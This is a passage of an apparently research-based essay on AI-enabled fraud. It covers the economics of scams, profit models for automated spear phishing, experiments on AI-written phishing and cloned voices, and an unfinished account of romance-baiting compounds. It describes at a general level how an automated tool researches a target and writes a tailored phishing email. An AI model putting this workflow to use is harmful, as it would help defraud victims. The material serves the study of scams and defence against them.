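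The researchers who want more fraud tests agree with much of this. Heiding and Lermen want email systems to verify senders cryptographically and sellers of web addresses to check their customers' identity, although they also want the law to make AI companies monitor for misuse. Gressel and his colleagues ask governments to cooperate against the syndicates, cut off their money and treat trafficked workers as victims. A report from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, described in Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, calls for an AI Crime Taskforce in Britain's National Crime Agency. Even OpenAI has argued that helping people check whether something is a scam will prevent more harm than banning scammers, though it has an interest in this view because it sells the tool people would use to check.

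### Do extreme scenarios distort policy?

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who work at or with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that policymakers have been worrying about the wrong kind of crime. They say that stories of AI breaking loose and hacking into power grids strongly influence regulation, while criminals' real use of AI is "prosaic". On the underground forums they studied, people mostly use AI to expand schemes that were already automated, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

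They suspect that the dramatic warnings also suit the industry by making the technology look powerful, which attracts investors, and by encouraging rules that only large companies can afford to follow. They tell governments and companies "don't panic". Collier told the University of Edinburgh that the immediate danger comes from businesses and the public adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals can easily attack. The three also suggest that some of the most useful policies may have nothing to do with policing, because programmers who lose their jobs to AI may drift into crime.

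This argument has less bearing on weapons than it may seem to. Hughes and his colleagues have runaway AI in mind as the extreme scenario, and they didn't look for people seeking help with pathogens. They also studied open forums and left out serious organised crime, which runs the romance-baiting compounds. The Lancaster researchers, who looked at crime more widely, report a substantial acceleration in crime that uses AI. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra also makes the hacking scenarios less far-fetched.

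People who would test weapons first can add that defences outside the model work much faster against fraud than against weapons. Better ventilation and disease surveillance would help against an engineered pathogen, but they take years to build, and a developer must decide now whether to release a model.

Protection inside the model also has some value. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the systems around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Hughes and his colleagues' findings support this. They conclude that even safeguards people can get round fairly easily add enough trouble and cost to slow large-scale criminal use. They want companies to keep improving these safeguards, which requires testing whether they work.

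An AI company's testing budget won't pay for detectives or bank fraud teams, so much of the case for other defences applies to governments. A tester with a fixed budget would do better to choose tests whose results others can use. For example, a bank could design a warning around the point at which a chatbot usually asks for money, but it couldn't do anything with a 74% score on a persuasion benchmark.

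### Where the views differ on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it comes down to questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. **How much does AI change the cost and profit of a scam?** Fraud researchers expect cheap conversation to bring in many more victims. But Mirsky himself suggests that compounds may not yet feel forced to automate, because trafficked workers cost them almost nothing.
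2. **Do AI-written messages and cloned voices fool more people?** If they only match what criminals could already produce, the gain is in labour and not in persuasion.
3. **Can a chatbot win the trust that a romance scam needs?** A week of friendly chat is much shorter than a real scam, and installing an app is much easier than handing over savings.
4. **Do current fraud tests measure the right thing?** A test may miss the danger if it looks for openly criminal requests, or if the "victim" is another model.
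5. **Has AI visibly increased fraud?** The Cambridge and Lancaster researchers give different answers, and victims often can't tell whether they were talking to a machine.
6. **How much does AI help with biological and chemical weapons?** Supporters of weapons testing think that it could remove an important obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the hardest obstacles lie outside the model.
7. **How likely is a catastrophe, and how does it compare with many ordinary losses?** Evidence can narrow the estimates of probability, but people still have to decide how to weigh deaths against stolen savings.
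8. **Would another test change what anyone does?** The answer depends on what developers, banks and governments already know, and on whether they would act on the result.

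## How AI changes the cost and profit of a scam

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but once somebody replies, the scammer has to spend time answering questions, building trust and calming doubts, and most people who reply never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why so many scam emails sound absurd. In one online collection, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned another West African country, even though Nigeria had become widely associated with fraud. A more believable story would bring in more replies, but mostly from people who would take up the scammer's time and then back out.

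### False positives for criminals

Herley treats the scammer's choice of whom to pursue like a medical test that can go wrong. A true positive is someone the scammer pursues who pays in the end. A false positive is someone he pursues who pays nothing. If d is the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing one person, then pursuing everybody is profitable only when

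d > C / (G + C)

In a hypothetical scam, a gang gets $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 in wages on each conversation. Talking to everyone who replies is profitable only if more than 1% of them send money. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for 2 cents, that threshold drops to 0.001%, or one person in 100,000. If one in 1,000 people who reply sends money, a thousand conversations bring in $2,000 either way, but they cost $20,000 with human staff and $20 with the chatbot.

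With conversations that cheap, the scammer no longer needs a ridiculous story to keep doubters away. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) reached this conclusion in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. They thought experiments on whether ChatGPT wrote better phishing emails missed the main risk, because scams were limited by the work of persuading people after they had replied. They also expected a subtle, adaptable chatbot to find many more victims than a story about a Nigerian king.

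Herley's model gives a rough idea of how many more. A scammer who can't afford to pursue everybody has to use whatever clues he has to pick the likeliest victims. In Herley's main example, if the scammer compares a random person who would pay with a random person who wouldn't, he can tell which is which 90% of the time. His gain from a victim is nine times the cost of an attempt. When one person in ten would pay, he profits most by pursuing 82% of those people and 18% of everyone else. When only one in 100 would pay, he profits most by pursuing 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else. Potential victims are ten times rarer in the second case, but actual victims are 24 times rarer, because the scammer can't find most of the people who would pay without spending too much on people who wouldn't.

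Herley wrote this long before chatbots could run a scam, but the same curve shows how cheaper conversations would change the results. If one person in 100 is still a potential victim but each attempt costs a tenth as much, the scammer's best strategy is to pursue about 80% of the people who would pay and 17% of everyone else. The scammer then holds nearly 11 times as many conversations for about the same total cost, and gets 2.4 times as many victims. The additional victims were safe before only because finding them wasn't profitable.

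Cheaper conversations also make a scam less risky for the scammer. Herley describes an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries. This attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 2 cents per attempt, the same budget would cover half a million tries, and the attacker would almost certainly find some victims. An established gang can survive a long run of failures, so the lower risk matters more to a beginner.

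AI would also weaken one of Herley's suggested defences, which is to waste scammers' time with fake victims, as some volunteers already do for fun. He calculated that making real victims ten times rarer could in some cases cut the number caught a thousandfold. The defence works because every fake victim uses up labour. A chatbot can talk to fake victims all day for pennies, although they would still waste some of the scammers' time if a person had to take over to ask for money.

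Little data supports the model. A commentary on Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, objects that Herley counted how often emails mention Nigeria without knowing which emails persuade people to pay. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian ones because they can't afford anything better, and seldom succeed. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the emails, but the threshold calculation doesn't depend on that explanation.

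### What an automated phishing email earns

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, estimated the profit from a tool they had built and tried on volunteers. The tool looks up a person online, writes a tailored email and sends it. Their model is short:

revenue per target = payoff × click rate × conversion rate

cost per target = wage × time + fixed cost

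The payoff is the money from one successful theft. The wage is what the phisher could have earned in another job during the same time, so a profit of zero means phishing pays the same as that job.

For the fully automated emails, the payoff is $136, the click rate is 53.8% and the conversion rate is 2.35%. Each email takes one minute of the phisher's time, valued at the world average wage of $2.25 an hour. The fixed cost is 5 cents, 4 for the AI model and 1 for web domains, which the phisher has to keep replacing as spam filters detect them.

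revenue = $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 = $1.72

cost = $2.25 × 1/60 + $0.05 = $0.09

That leaves $1.63 per target, or about $98 an hour at 60 emails an hour.

Emails by human experts had almost the same click rate, 54.2%, but earned only $1.20 an hour, because the researchers counted 30 minutes of work for each one. Having a person check and improve the AI's emails raised the click rate slightly, to 56%, but lowered the profit to about $40 an hour. In this model, AI makes phishing more profitable almost entirely by saving labour.

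The phisher also has to pay for the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building it takes 260 hours of programming at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At $1.63 per target, the phisher recovers this after 9,878 targets, which takes about 165 hours of sending.

These results depend heavily on the click rate, which comes from a group of about 25 people. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger field experiment at a university, in which about 10% of recipients clicked on AI-personalised emails. Costs were similarly low, at about 3 cents an email. The table shows the profit model's results for both click rates at each of the three conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues considered.

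| Click rate | Conversion rate | Profit per target | Profit per hour | Targets needed to recover $16,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 7.9% | $5.69 | $342 | 2,832 |
| 53.8% | 2.35% | $1.63 | $98 | 9,878 |
| 53.8% | 0.6% | $0.35 | $21 | 45,860 |
| 10% | 7.9% | $0.99 | $59 | about 16,300 |
| 10% | 2.35% | $0.23 | $14 | about 69,000 |
| 10% | 0.6% | −$0.006 | −$0.35 | never |

With the lower click rate and the middle conversion rate, phishing still pays several times the world average wage, but the phisher needs more than 1,100 hours of sending to recover the cost of the tool. At the lowest conversion rate he makes a small loss. Even at the middle conversion rate, someone who could earn the average American wage of $34.55 an hour would end up about $18 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job.

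The comparison with human experts is also too favourable to AI. The experts sent the same email about a research project to all two dozen people in their group, without researching each person separately, but the researchers counted 30 minutes of work for every recipient. If those 30 minutes are spread over the whole group, the experts earn about $80 an hour, not far below the AI's $98. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience, where automatic tailoring should have an advantage. But for a small group of similar people, most of the apparent uplift comes from how the researchers counted the experts' time.

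### The missing work after the click

The conversion rate is the weakest number in the model. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing: a median of 2.35% across industries, 0.6% for real estate, and 7.9% for food and drink. The true rate could be higher if people who fall for an email are easy to fool again, or lower if many of them notice something wrong before they type in a password. The $136 payoff comes from industry estimates that mix worthless passwords with large thefts.

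AI could also raise the profit from a scam. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Goregaokar describes a fake employer that puts programmers through several rounds of interviews to get into their email accounts. Thieves have usually sold or used stolen logins quickly. With AI to read years of messages cheaply, they could wait to use a login until the owner had just sold a house. Goregaokar says the scam doesn't strictly require AI, but the labour used to make it too expensive to try on ordinary people.

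Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. By Herley's reasoning, that time could be the biggest cost. At a conversion rate of 2.35%, about 42 of every 43 people who click are false positives. If the phisher had to spend ten minutes on each person who clicked, his profit would fall from $98 an hour to about $13. If a fake website collected the passwords without his help, he might have little extra work until he tried to empty the accounts.

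Fraud testers would therefore learn more by tracking what people do after they click than by measuring the click rate again. They could run a harmless imitation scam and record how many people would have handed over money or a password, and how much human work it took to persuade them. Heiding and colleagues say they want to study this stage next.

### Getting the money out

A thief with a stolen bank password still has to move the money somewhere the bank can't recover it. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that this is much harder than stealing the password. In the United States, Regulation E limits a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly, and the bank has to cover the rest. If customers could easily make irreversible, untraceable transfers online, a dishonest customer could send money to himself, claim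 that a thief had done it, and collect a refund. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse transfers that need only a password, and usually want to see or speak to the customer before sending money irreversibly.

Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Many of them think they have found a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 as commission and forwards $90 by an irreversible method. When the victim reports the theft, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule. The thief's $90 therefore comes from the mule, not the victim. If the mule can't repay, a bank takes the loss.

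Mules don't last long, because banks freeze their accounts once the victims complain. In a later paper, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate that there could be up to 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. They think the shortage of mules helps explain why criminals offered stolen logins for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

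If mules are the bottleneck, better phishing may not lead to much more theft. Say a gang has 10,000 stolen passwords and 100 mules who can each handle one transfer. It can empty 100 accounts. If AI helps it steal 20,000 passwords, it can still empty only 100, though it can choose richer ones. Florêncio and Herley used the same reasoning to argue that a small reduction in stolen passwords wouldn't reduce fraud at all.

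But recruiting mules is itself a kind of scam, and AI could help with it. A chatbot could interview applicants for the fake job and keep reassuring them afterwards. AI would help less with the physical and legal obstacles. US banks generally want official identification and a visit to a branch before they open an account, and they can still freeze the account later.

Florêncio and Herley limit their argument to passwords stolen from American consumers, and it doesn't apply well to romance-baiting. Those victims send the money themselves, so the bank has no unauthorised transfer to reverse, and the scammer may not need a mule to make the payment irreversible. Scammers also have ways to collect money that were less important or didn't exist in 2010. On Complex Systems, the host Patrick McKenzie explains that banks try to make illegal transfers hard enough that criminals must expose themselves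 or an accomplice. Many scammers therefore ask for gift cards or cryptocurrency, where the checks are weaker.

By lowering scammers' costs, AI is therefore more likely to increase losses in scams where victims make the payment themselves. This is a reason to spend more of a fraud-testing budget on long conversations that end in a payment, and less on emails designed to steal passwords.

### When too many scammers chase the same money

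A single phisher who gets a new tool can make a good profit until the others get it too. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to a fishing ground open to anyone. The money that phishers can steal is limited, and it shrinks as they take it and as victims become more careful. New phishers keep arriving until the average one earns no more than he could elsewhere. Herley told Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that phishing pays like other low-skill jobs.

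They conclude that making phishing cheaper can reduce the total amount stolen. In a hypothetical market, the average batch of phishing emails earns $10, minus $1 for every 1,000 batches that all phishers send in a month. If a batch costs $4 to send, phishers keep joining until a batch earns only $4. They then send 6,000 batches a month and steal $24,000. If automation cuts the cost to $1, they send 9,000 batches, which is 50% more, but each earns only $1, so they steal $9,000.

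However, the result depends on where the market starts. If a batch costs $8, phishers send 2,000 batches and steal $16,000. Cutting the cost to $5 raises the number of batches to 5,000 and the total stolen to $25,000. The higher cost had kept most phishers away, so there was plenty of money left to take. Herley and Florêncio assume that phishing is already overcrowded. They have indirect signs of this, such as PayPal's 2007 statement that phishing wasn't among its five biggest loss threats, but they don't try to measure the pool.

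The pessimistic forecast for phishers may well fit ordinary phishing, because it was already cheap in 2008. Romance-baiting needs far more labour, so it is probably closer to the second case, where lower costs mean more theft. However, compounds that use trafficked workers may save little from AI. AI could also enlarge the pool by letting gangs reach victims in more languages, or shrink it if people became so used to convincing fakes that they stopped trusting strangers online.

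Heiding and colleagues accept that the large profits they describe might last only until people adapt. Their figure of $98 an hour applies to an early user of the tool, so multiplying it by the number of phishers in the world would greatly exaggerate the likely losses.

### Cheaper filters for defenders

The same fall in costs helps people who block phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 emails for phishing costs $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. That is less than a cent per email, while the phisher spends 5 cents per email on the model and domains. In the researchers' experiment, ordinary spam filters blocked none of the AI-written emails, but an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged all of them as suspicious. It caught about 97% of a larger set of 363 phishing emails.

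But the defender also has to check legitimate emails, and Heiding and colleagues use an estimate that only about 1% of all email is phishing. A thousand emails would then include ten phishing attempts, and a filter as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet would catch nearly all of them. If phishing emails cost recipients an average of $1.72 each, as in the main row of the profit model, the filter would prevent about $17 in losses, so even the most expensive of the three models would be worth using. With the 10% click rate, the average loss per phishing email is 32 cents, and the filter would save only about $3.

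Heiding and colleagues are more optimistic. They calculate that Claude Opus would pay for itself at their lowest conversion rate if 1.12% of emails were phishing. But that figure is right only if everyone who receives a phishing email clicks on it. At their own click rate of 53.8%, about 2.1% of emails would have to be phishing. A company could reduce the cost by using a simple filter first and sending only the doubtful emails to the model.

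False alarms from an AI email filter could cost more than running the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't wrongly flag any legitimate emails in the larger test, but there were only 18 of them, so its true error rate could be as high as about 15%. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate emails, it would stop roughly as many real messages as phishing attempts. A company that loses its customers' real emails can't afford more false positives, unlike scammers, whose conversations are getting cheaper.

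## Whether AI-written phishing and cloned voices fool more people

The profit from automated phishing depends heavily on whether the click rate is closer to 54% or to 10%. The two experiments behind these figures had very different recipients, models and warnings, and also used different comparison emails.

### An experiment with 101 volunteers

The 54% comes from Heiding and colleagues, who recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered each a $5 gift card. The volunteers expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers didn't tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded. The volunteers gave their university and field of work when they signed up, which helped the AI tool find the right person online.

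The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The control group received a real spam email about a research workshop, toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. For the second group, the researchers used standard advice on persuasion to write their own email, in which a scholar at a top university offered a few places on a research project. For the third group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote a separate email for each person. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but two of the researchers checked them and sometimes corrected them.

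In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for the human experts' emails, 54% for the AI's and 56% for the AI's with human edits. With about 25 people in each group, these percentages represent roughly 3, 13, 14 and 14 people. The groups were large enough to show that the tailored emails drew more clicks than the spam, but too small to show that the AI was as good as the experts, because a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction could produce the same result by chance.

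A formatting error weakens the comparison further. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as planned. The large link may have been easier to notice, or the mistake may have made the sender seem more human. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may also have been due to chance. If the error did help, the AI did better than the experts' email would have done without it.

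The volunteers' explanations suggest that personal details helped the tailored emails work. About 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups said these details had made them trust the message, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Volunteers praised the writing and layout of the AI and expert emails about equally often.

AI had done worse in an earlier experiment led by Heiding, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. Emails written by GPT-4 reached click rates of up to 44%, while emails written by people using psychological techniques reached 79%. The two experiments used different volunteers and emails, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely. But Heiding's team judged how many of the AI's emails they would have sent unchanged, and that share rose from 25% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

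### An experiment with 7,700 university employees

Czybik and colleagues tested far more people, without asking for volunteers. They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff imitation phishing emails as training, and included all 7,741 employees whose addresses they had collected. A week before the first email, every employee received a message announcing the training and giving advice on how to spot phishing.

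The researchers compared four kinds of email:

| Email | Sent | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same email for everyone, written by a person | 2,166 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Same email for everyone, written by AI | 2,165 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% click rate for the AI's personalised emails is a share of the emails sent, while the other rates are shares of the emails that arrived. As a share of those that arrived, it was 10.4%.

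The first two rows are the best test of whether AI's fluent writing by itself fools more people, and in that test it did not. The human-written email was an ordinary password-reset scam from the university's earlier training. The AI-written email was a survey invitation, which the researchers picked as the best of three GPT-4o drafts. The difference between 4.1% and 3.7% is small enough to be chance.

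For the personalised emails, the researchers gave the AI only an email address. It ran a web search, summarised the first five pages, chose a suitable false sender and wrote the message, for about 3 cents per email. The models were small enough to run on a single rented graphics processor, so a criminal who worked this way wouldn't need an account with an AI company.

The human author, a senior researcher who specialised in phishing, had the same information and choice of senders as the AI, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. With only 100 emails, the true click rate for the human's emails could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

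The AI was still much more productive. At seven minutes per email, the researcher would have needed about 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people in the AI's group. One graphics processor produced an email every 45 seconds, so at the rates in the table it would get about eight clicks an hour, compared with the researcher's two. A criminal who wants to get into one particular person's account might still prefer an email written by the researcher, since each of those was more likely to get a click.

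Personalisation by AI appears to raise the click rate by a factor of about one and a half to two, less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, but most people who received a generic one did not. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 600 recipients of generic emails who did have public information. They clicked more often than the other recipients of generic emails, at rates of about 7% for the AI-written email and 5% for the human-written one.

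The gain was also very uneven. Among people with little or a moderate amount of information online, more than 12% clicked on a personalised email. Among those with the most information, only 6.3% did, hardly more than the 5.6% and 5.3% who clicked on the generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased it into emails with fewer recognisable details. A better model might not have this problem. People with long public profiles, such as professors, may also have learned to ignore unexpected invitations because they receive so many.

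### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

Much of the gap existed before any personalisation. Heiding's volunteers clicked on ordinary spam 12% of the time, about three times as often as the Braunschweig staff clicked on a generic email. The 12% represents only about three people, so the factor of three is very rough. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails from strangers, and many were students who might welcome a research opportunity. The staff were at work, had received training, and knew a test was coming.

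The AI tools also differed. Heiding and colleagues used leading 2024 models, which started with each volunteer's university and field and could keep searching until they had enough information. Czybik and colleagues used small models and a fixed number of search results. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few people who had consented. The same staff also clicked far more often, at a rate of 24%, when a skilled person wrote the emails using the same facts, which is further evidence that the small models left room for improvement.

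For a mass campaign, 10% is the more realistic starting point, because real targets haven't signed up for a study. But it is probably too low for a criminal using a current model on people who haven't just been warned. An ordinary spam filter might not reduce the rate much. The Braunschweig researchers arranged for their emails to bypass the university's filter, but when they ran 3,949 of them through it, it flagged only one.

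Both experiments suggest that AI's advantage comes more from personalisation than from fluency. A well-written generic email did no better than a standard template in Braunschweig, and Heiding's volunteers often mentioned the personal details. But an email can feel personal without research into each recipient. The experts' single message probably worked because nearly any student or academic might want a place on a research project.

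The emails' topics may also explain some of the effect. In Braunschweig, the personalised emails were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey. The researchers would have needed a generic conference invitation to separate the effect of topic from that of personalisation.

AI's fluency may also help gangs more if they write badly in their victims' language. Neither experiment could show this, because the human writers already wrote well.

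Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on older volunteers but sent no human-written ones for comparison, so the 11% click rate can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

### Phone scams with AI voices

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, tested six AI voice systems in a survey of 4,100 US adults and interviewed 12 people in more depth. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, describes five scripts. In two, the caller claimed to be from MasterCard or Gmail. The other three involved a donation request, a grandmother and the police, and a sister in distress.

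Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, randomly assigned from 37 versions, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The versions differed in script and voice system, and some used a human voice for comparison.

Across all the scripts, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was highest, at 36.1%, for the script with a distressed sister, whose voice was cloned with ElevenLabs software. The odds of complying were about five times as high for the sister script as for the MasterCard script, and about three times as high for the donation and grandmother scripts. The odds for the Gmail script were no higher than for the MasterCard script.

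The story seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a machine told it. When a person read the donation script, 32.6% said yes or were unsure, nearly as many as for the cloned sister. In many comparisons, the best AI voices did about as well as people, and the Sesame system sometimes did slightly better. The researchers conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion, although they estimate that automated calls only roughly break even.

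These percentages don't show how many people would fall for a real call. "Unsure" counted the same as "yes", and saying yes is easy when no money is at stake. In a live call, a scammer can apply pressure and answer objections, but the listener can also ask a question only the real sister could answer. A recording prepared for a survey also can't use the voice of each participant's own sister, which a criminal would try to copy from a short social media clip.

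Participants correctly identified AI voices about 70% of the time, but they recognised human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the version. They weren't especially good at hearing the difference and tended to suspect that any voice was AI. People who often used AI were no better at spotting AI voices than people who never did.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Listening tests need to include real voices for the same reason. Someone who labels every recording fake will catch every clone, but would also reject real calls from family.

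Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial ElevenLabs tool. They played 304 listeners pairs of short clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that mistake for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices. The clones therefore sounded like the particular people they copied, as impersonation requires.

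Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. Longer clips made the task easier, and most clips in this test lasted only a few seconds.

Listeners found it even harder to tell clones from real voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 40 speakers, using about four minutes of recordings from each. Fifty listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan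 and colleagues, 2026), 172 adults aged 18 to 30 heard the same clones and real voices. They did better than chance, but they were no more accurate when they felt confident.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, an online game in which 1,768 players made more than 35,000 judgements about real recordings and the output of 138 voice systems. The table shows how often listeners in each test thought a voice was real.

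| Test | Listeners | Real voices judged real | AI voices judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | 50 | 72% | 70% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 64% | 29% |

The 29% figure in the last row covers many older systems that are easy to recognise. For commercial systems, which a scammer could rent, the figure was 39%, the same as in Barrington's test.

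Müller and Choong compared their results with those from a 2021 version of the game. Players' accuracy on fake voices had fallen only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, even though the technology had improved enormously. Their accuracy on real voices had fallen more, from 72.7% to 64.1%. The researchers believe people are losing trust in genuine recordings, and that this may be a bigger problem than the deception.

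Lavan and colleagues' work supports another possible explanation. They played the same 40 real recordings to two groups on the same day. Listeners judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when they were mixed with generic AI voices, which were easier to spot, but only 62% when they were mixed with clones. Hearing good fakes therefore makes people doubt real voices within the same session. The players in 2026 may have been reacting to the better fakes in the game, and they might be less suspicious of a phone call at home.

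People on the phone usually aren't looking for a fake, so all these tests probably overstate how often they would notice one. Knowing the speaker doesn't necessarily help. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Hearing a scam script doesn't seem to help either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 16 recordings of such scripts and did little better than guessing, despite being moderately to highly confident.

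Software does better than people on these recordings. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only about 84% of the time on one of the most common modern types of voice system, and such detectors often do badly on systems they weren't trained on. Even 94.5% might not be good enough for screening ordinary phone calls. If one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice and the detector wrongly flagged 5.5% of real voices, it would raise about 55 false alarms for every cloned call. A family would do better to hang up and ring the relative back on a number they already have, because that works however good the clone is.

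### A $25 million video call

In February 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker had paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake "chief financial officer". Müller and Choong also cite this case. At the phishing profit model's average of $136 per theft, a phisher would need about 184,000 victims to steal as much.

The case shows that an AI impersonation can be part of a very large theft. It doesn't show how much the AI added, because nobody knows whether the same worker would have paid after a forged email and an ordinary phone call. It is also a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because a $25 million loss is more likely to make the news than a call that a suspicious employee ends.

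Testing whether employees can recognise a fake executive would address only part of this risk. The loss also depends on how much one employee can send without a second person's approval. A company could test this cheaply by staging a false payment request and seeing where its checks stop the payment.

### Being fooled, clicking and losing money

Listening tests measure whether people are fooled, email experiments measure clicks, and the voice phishing survey measured what people said they would do. None of them measured lost money, and their results aren't directly interchangeable.

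People can believe a voice is real and still refuse to pay, or comply with a caller they think is an AI. In the voice phishing survey, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought it was an AI, perhaps because plenty of real companies use automated callers. A scam can therefore work without a perfect imitation, and a test that only measures whether people can tell AI voices from human ones may miss those who would pay a caller they knew was artificial.

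A click is also weak evidence of a loss. Even if someone then types in a password, the thief may still need a code from that person's phone to get in. Czybik and colleagues recommend this second check for all important accounts, and it works equally well against human and AI phishing.

More clicks may not bring a proportional increase in victims. Suppose a generic email to 10,000 people gets 400 clicks, and one in 40 of those who click loses money. That makes 10 victims. A personalised email to the same number of people gets 1,000 clicks, but the extra 600 come from more careful people, of whom only one in 150 loses money. That adds four victims, so clicks rise by 150% but victims by only 40%. Victims could also rise faster than clicks, if the personal details make people trust the fake website as well as the email.

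For a criminal trying to break into an organisation, the number of clicks may matter even less, because one stolen account can be enough. If each of n employees clicks independently with probability c, the chance of getting at least one click is

1 − (1 − c)^n

When a phishing email goes to 10 employees, raising the click rate from 4% to 10% roughly doubles the chance that at least one of them clicks, from 34% to 65%. With 100 employees, that chance is already 98% at the 4% click rate.

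## Whether chatbots can win the trust a romance scam needs

A phishing gang may need only one click, but a romance scammer has to hold a stranger's interest for weeks before asking for money. To find out whether AI could take over that work, Gressel and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds about how the gangs operate and what they use AI for. They then had a chatbot and a person each spend a week befriending the same volunteers.

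### Inside the compounds

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers took notes instead of recording the interviews to keep the interviewees safe.

Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built, with offices and dormitories, while others are old casinos or apartment blocks. One compound can house several "online investment companies" with their own HR departments and training courses. Managers set quotas and threaten violence against workers who miss them. They also keep workers in debt by overcharging for everyday things, and one worker even had to pay for "breathing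 seaside air".

The researchers divide the scam into three stages, called the hook, the line and the sinker. In the hook, workers start conversations with large numbers of strangers and quickly find out about their jobs, families and experience with investing. They drop people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, to try to avoid the false positives Cormac Herley describes, which are a daily problem for these workers.

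The line can last for months. The worker sends friendly messages every day, claims to share the target's interests and poses as a successful, self-made person. The worker gradually brings up investing as something they happen to be good at. If the target insists on a video call, the gang may use face-swapping software or a stand-in.

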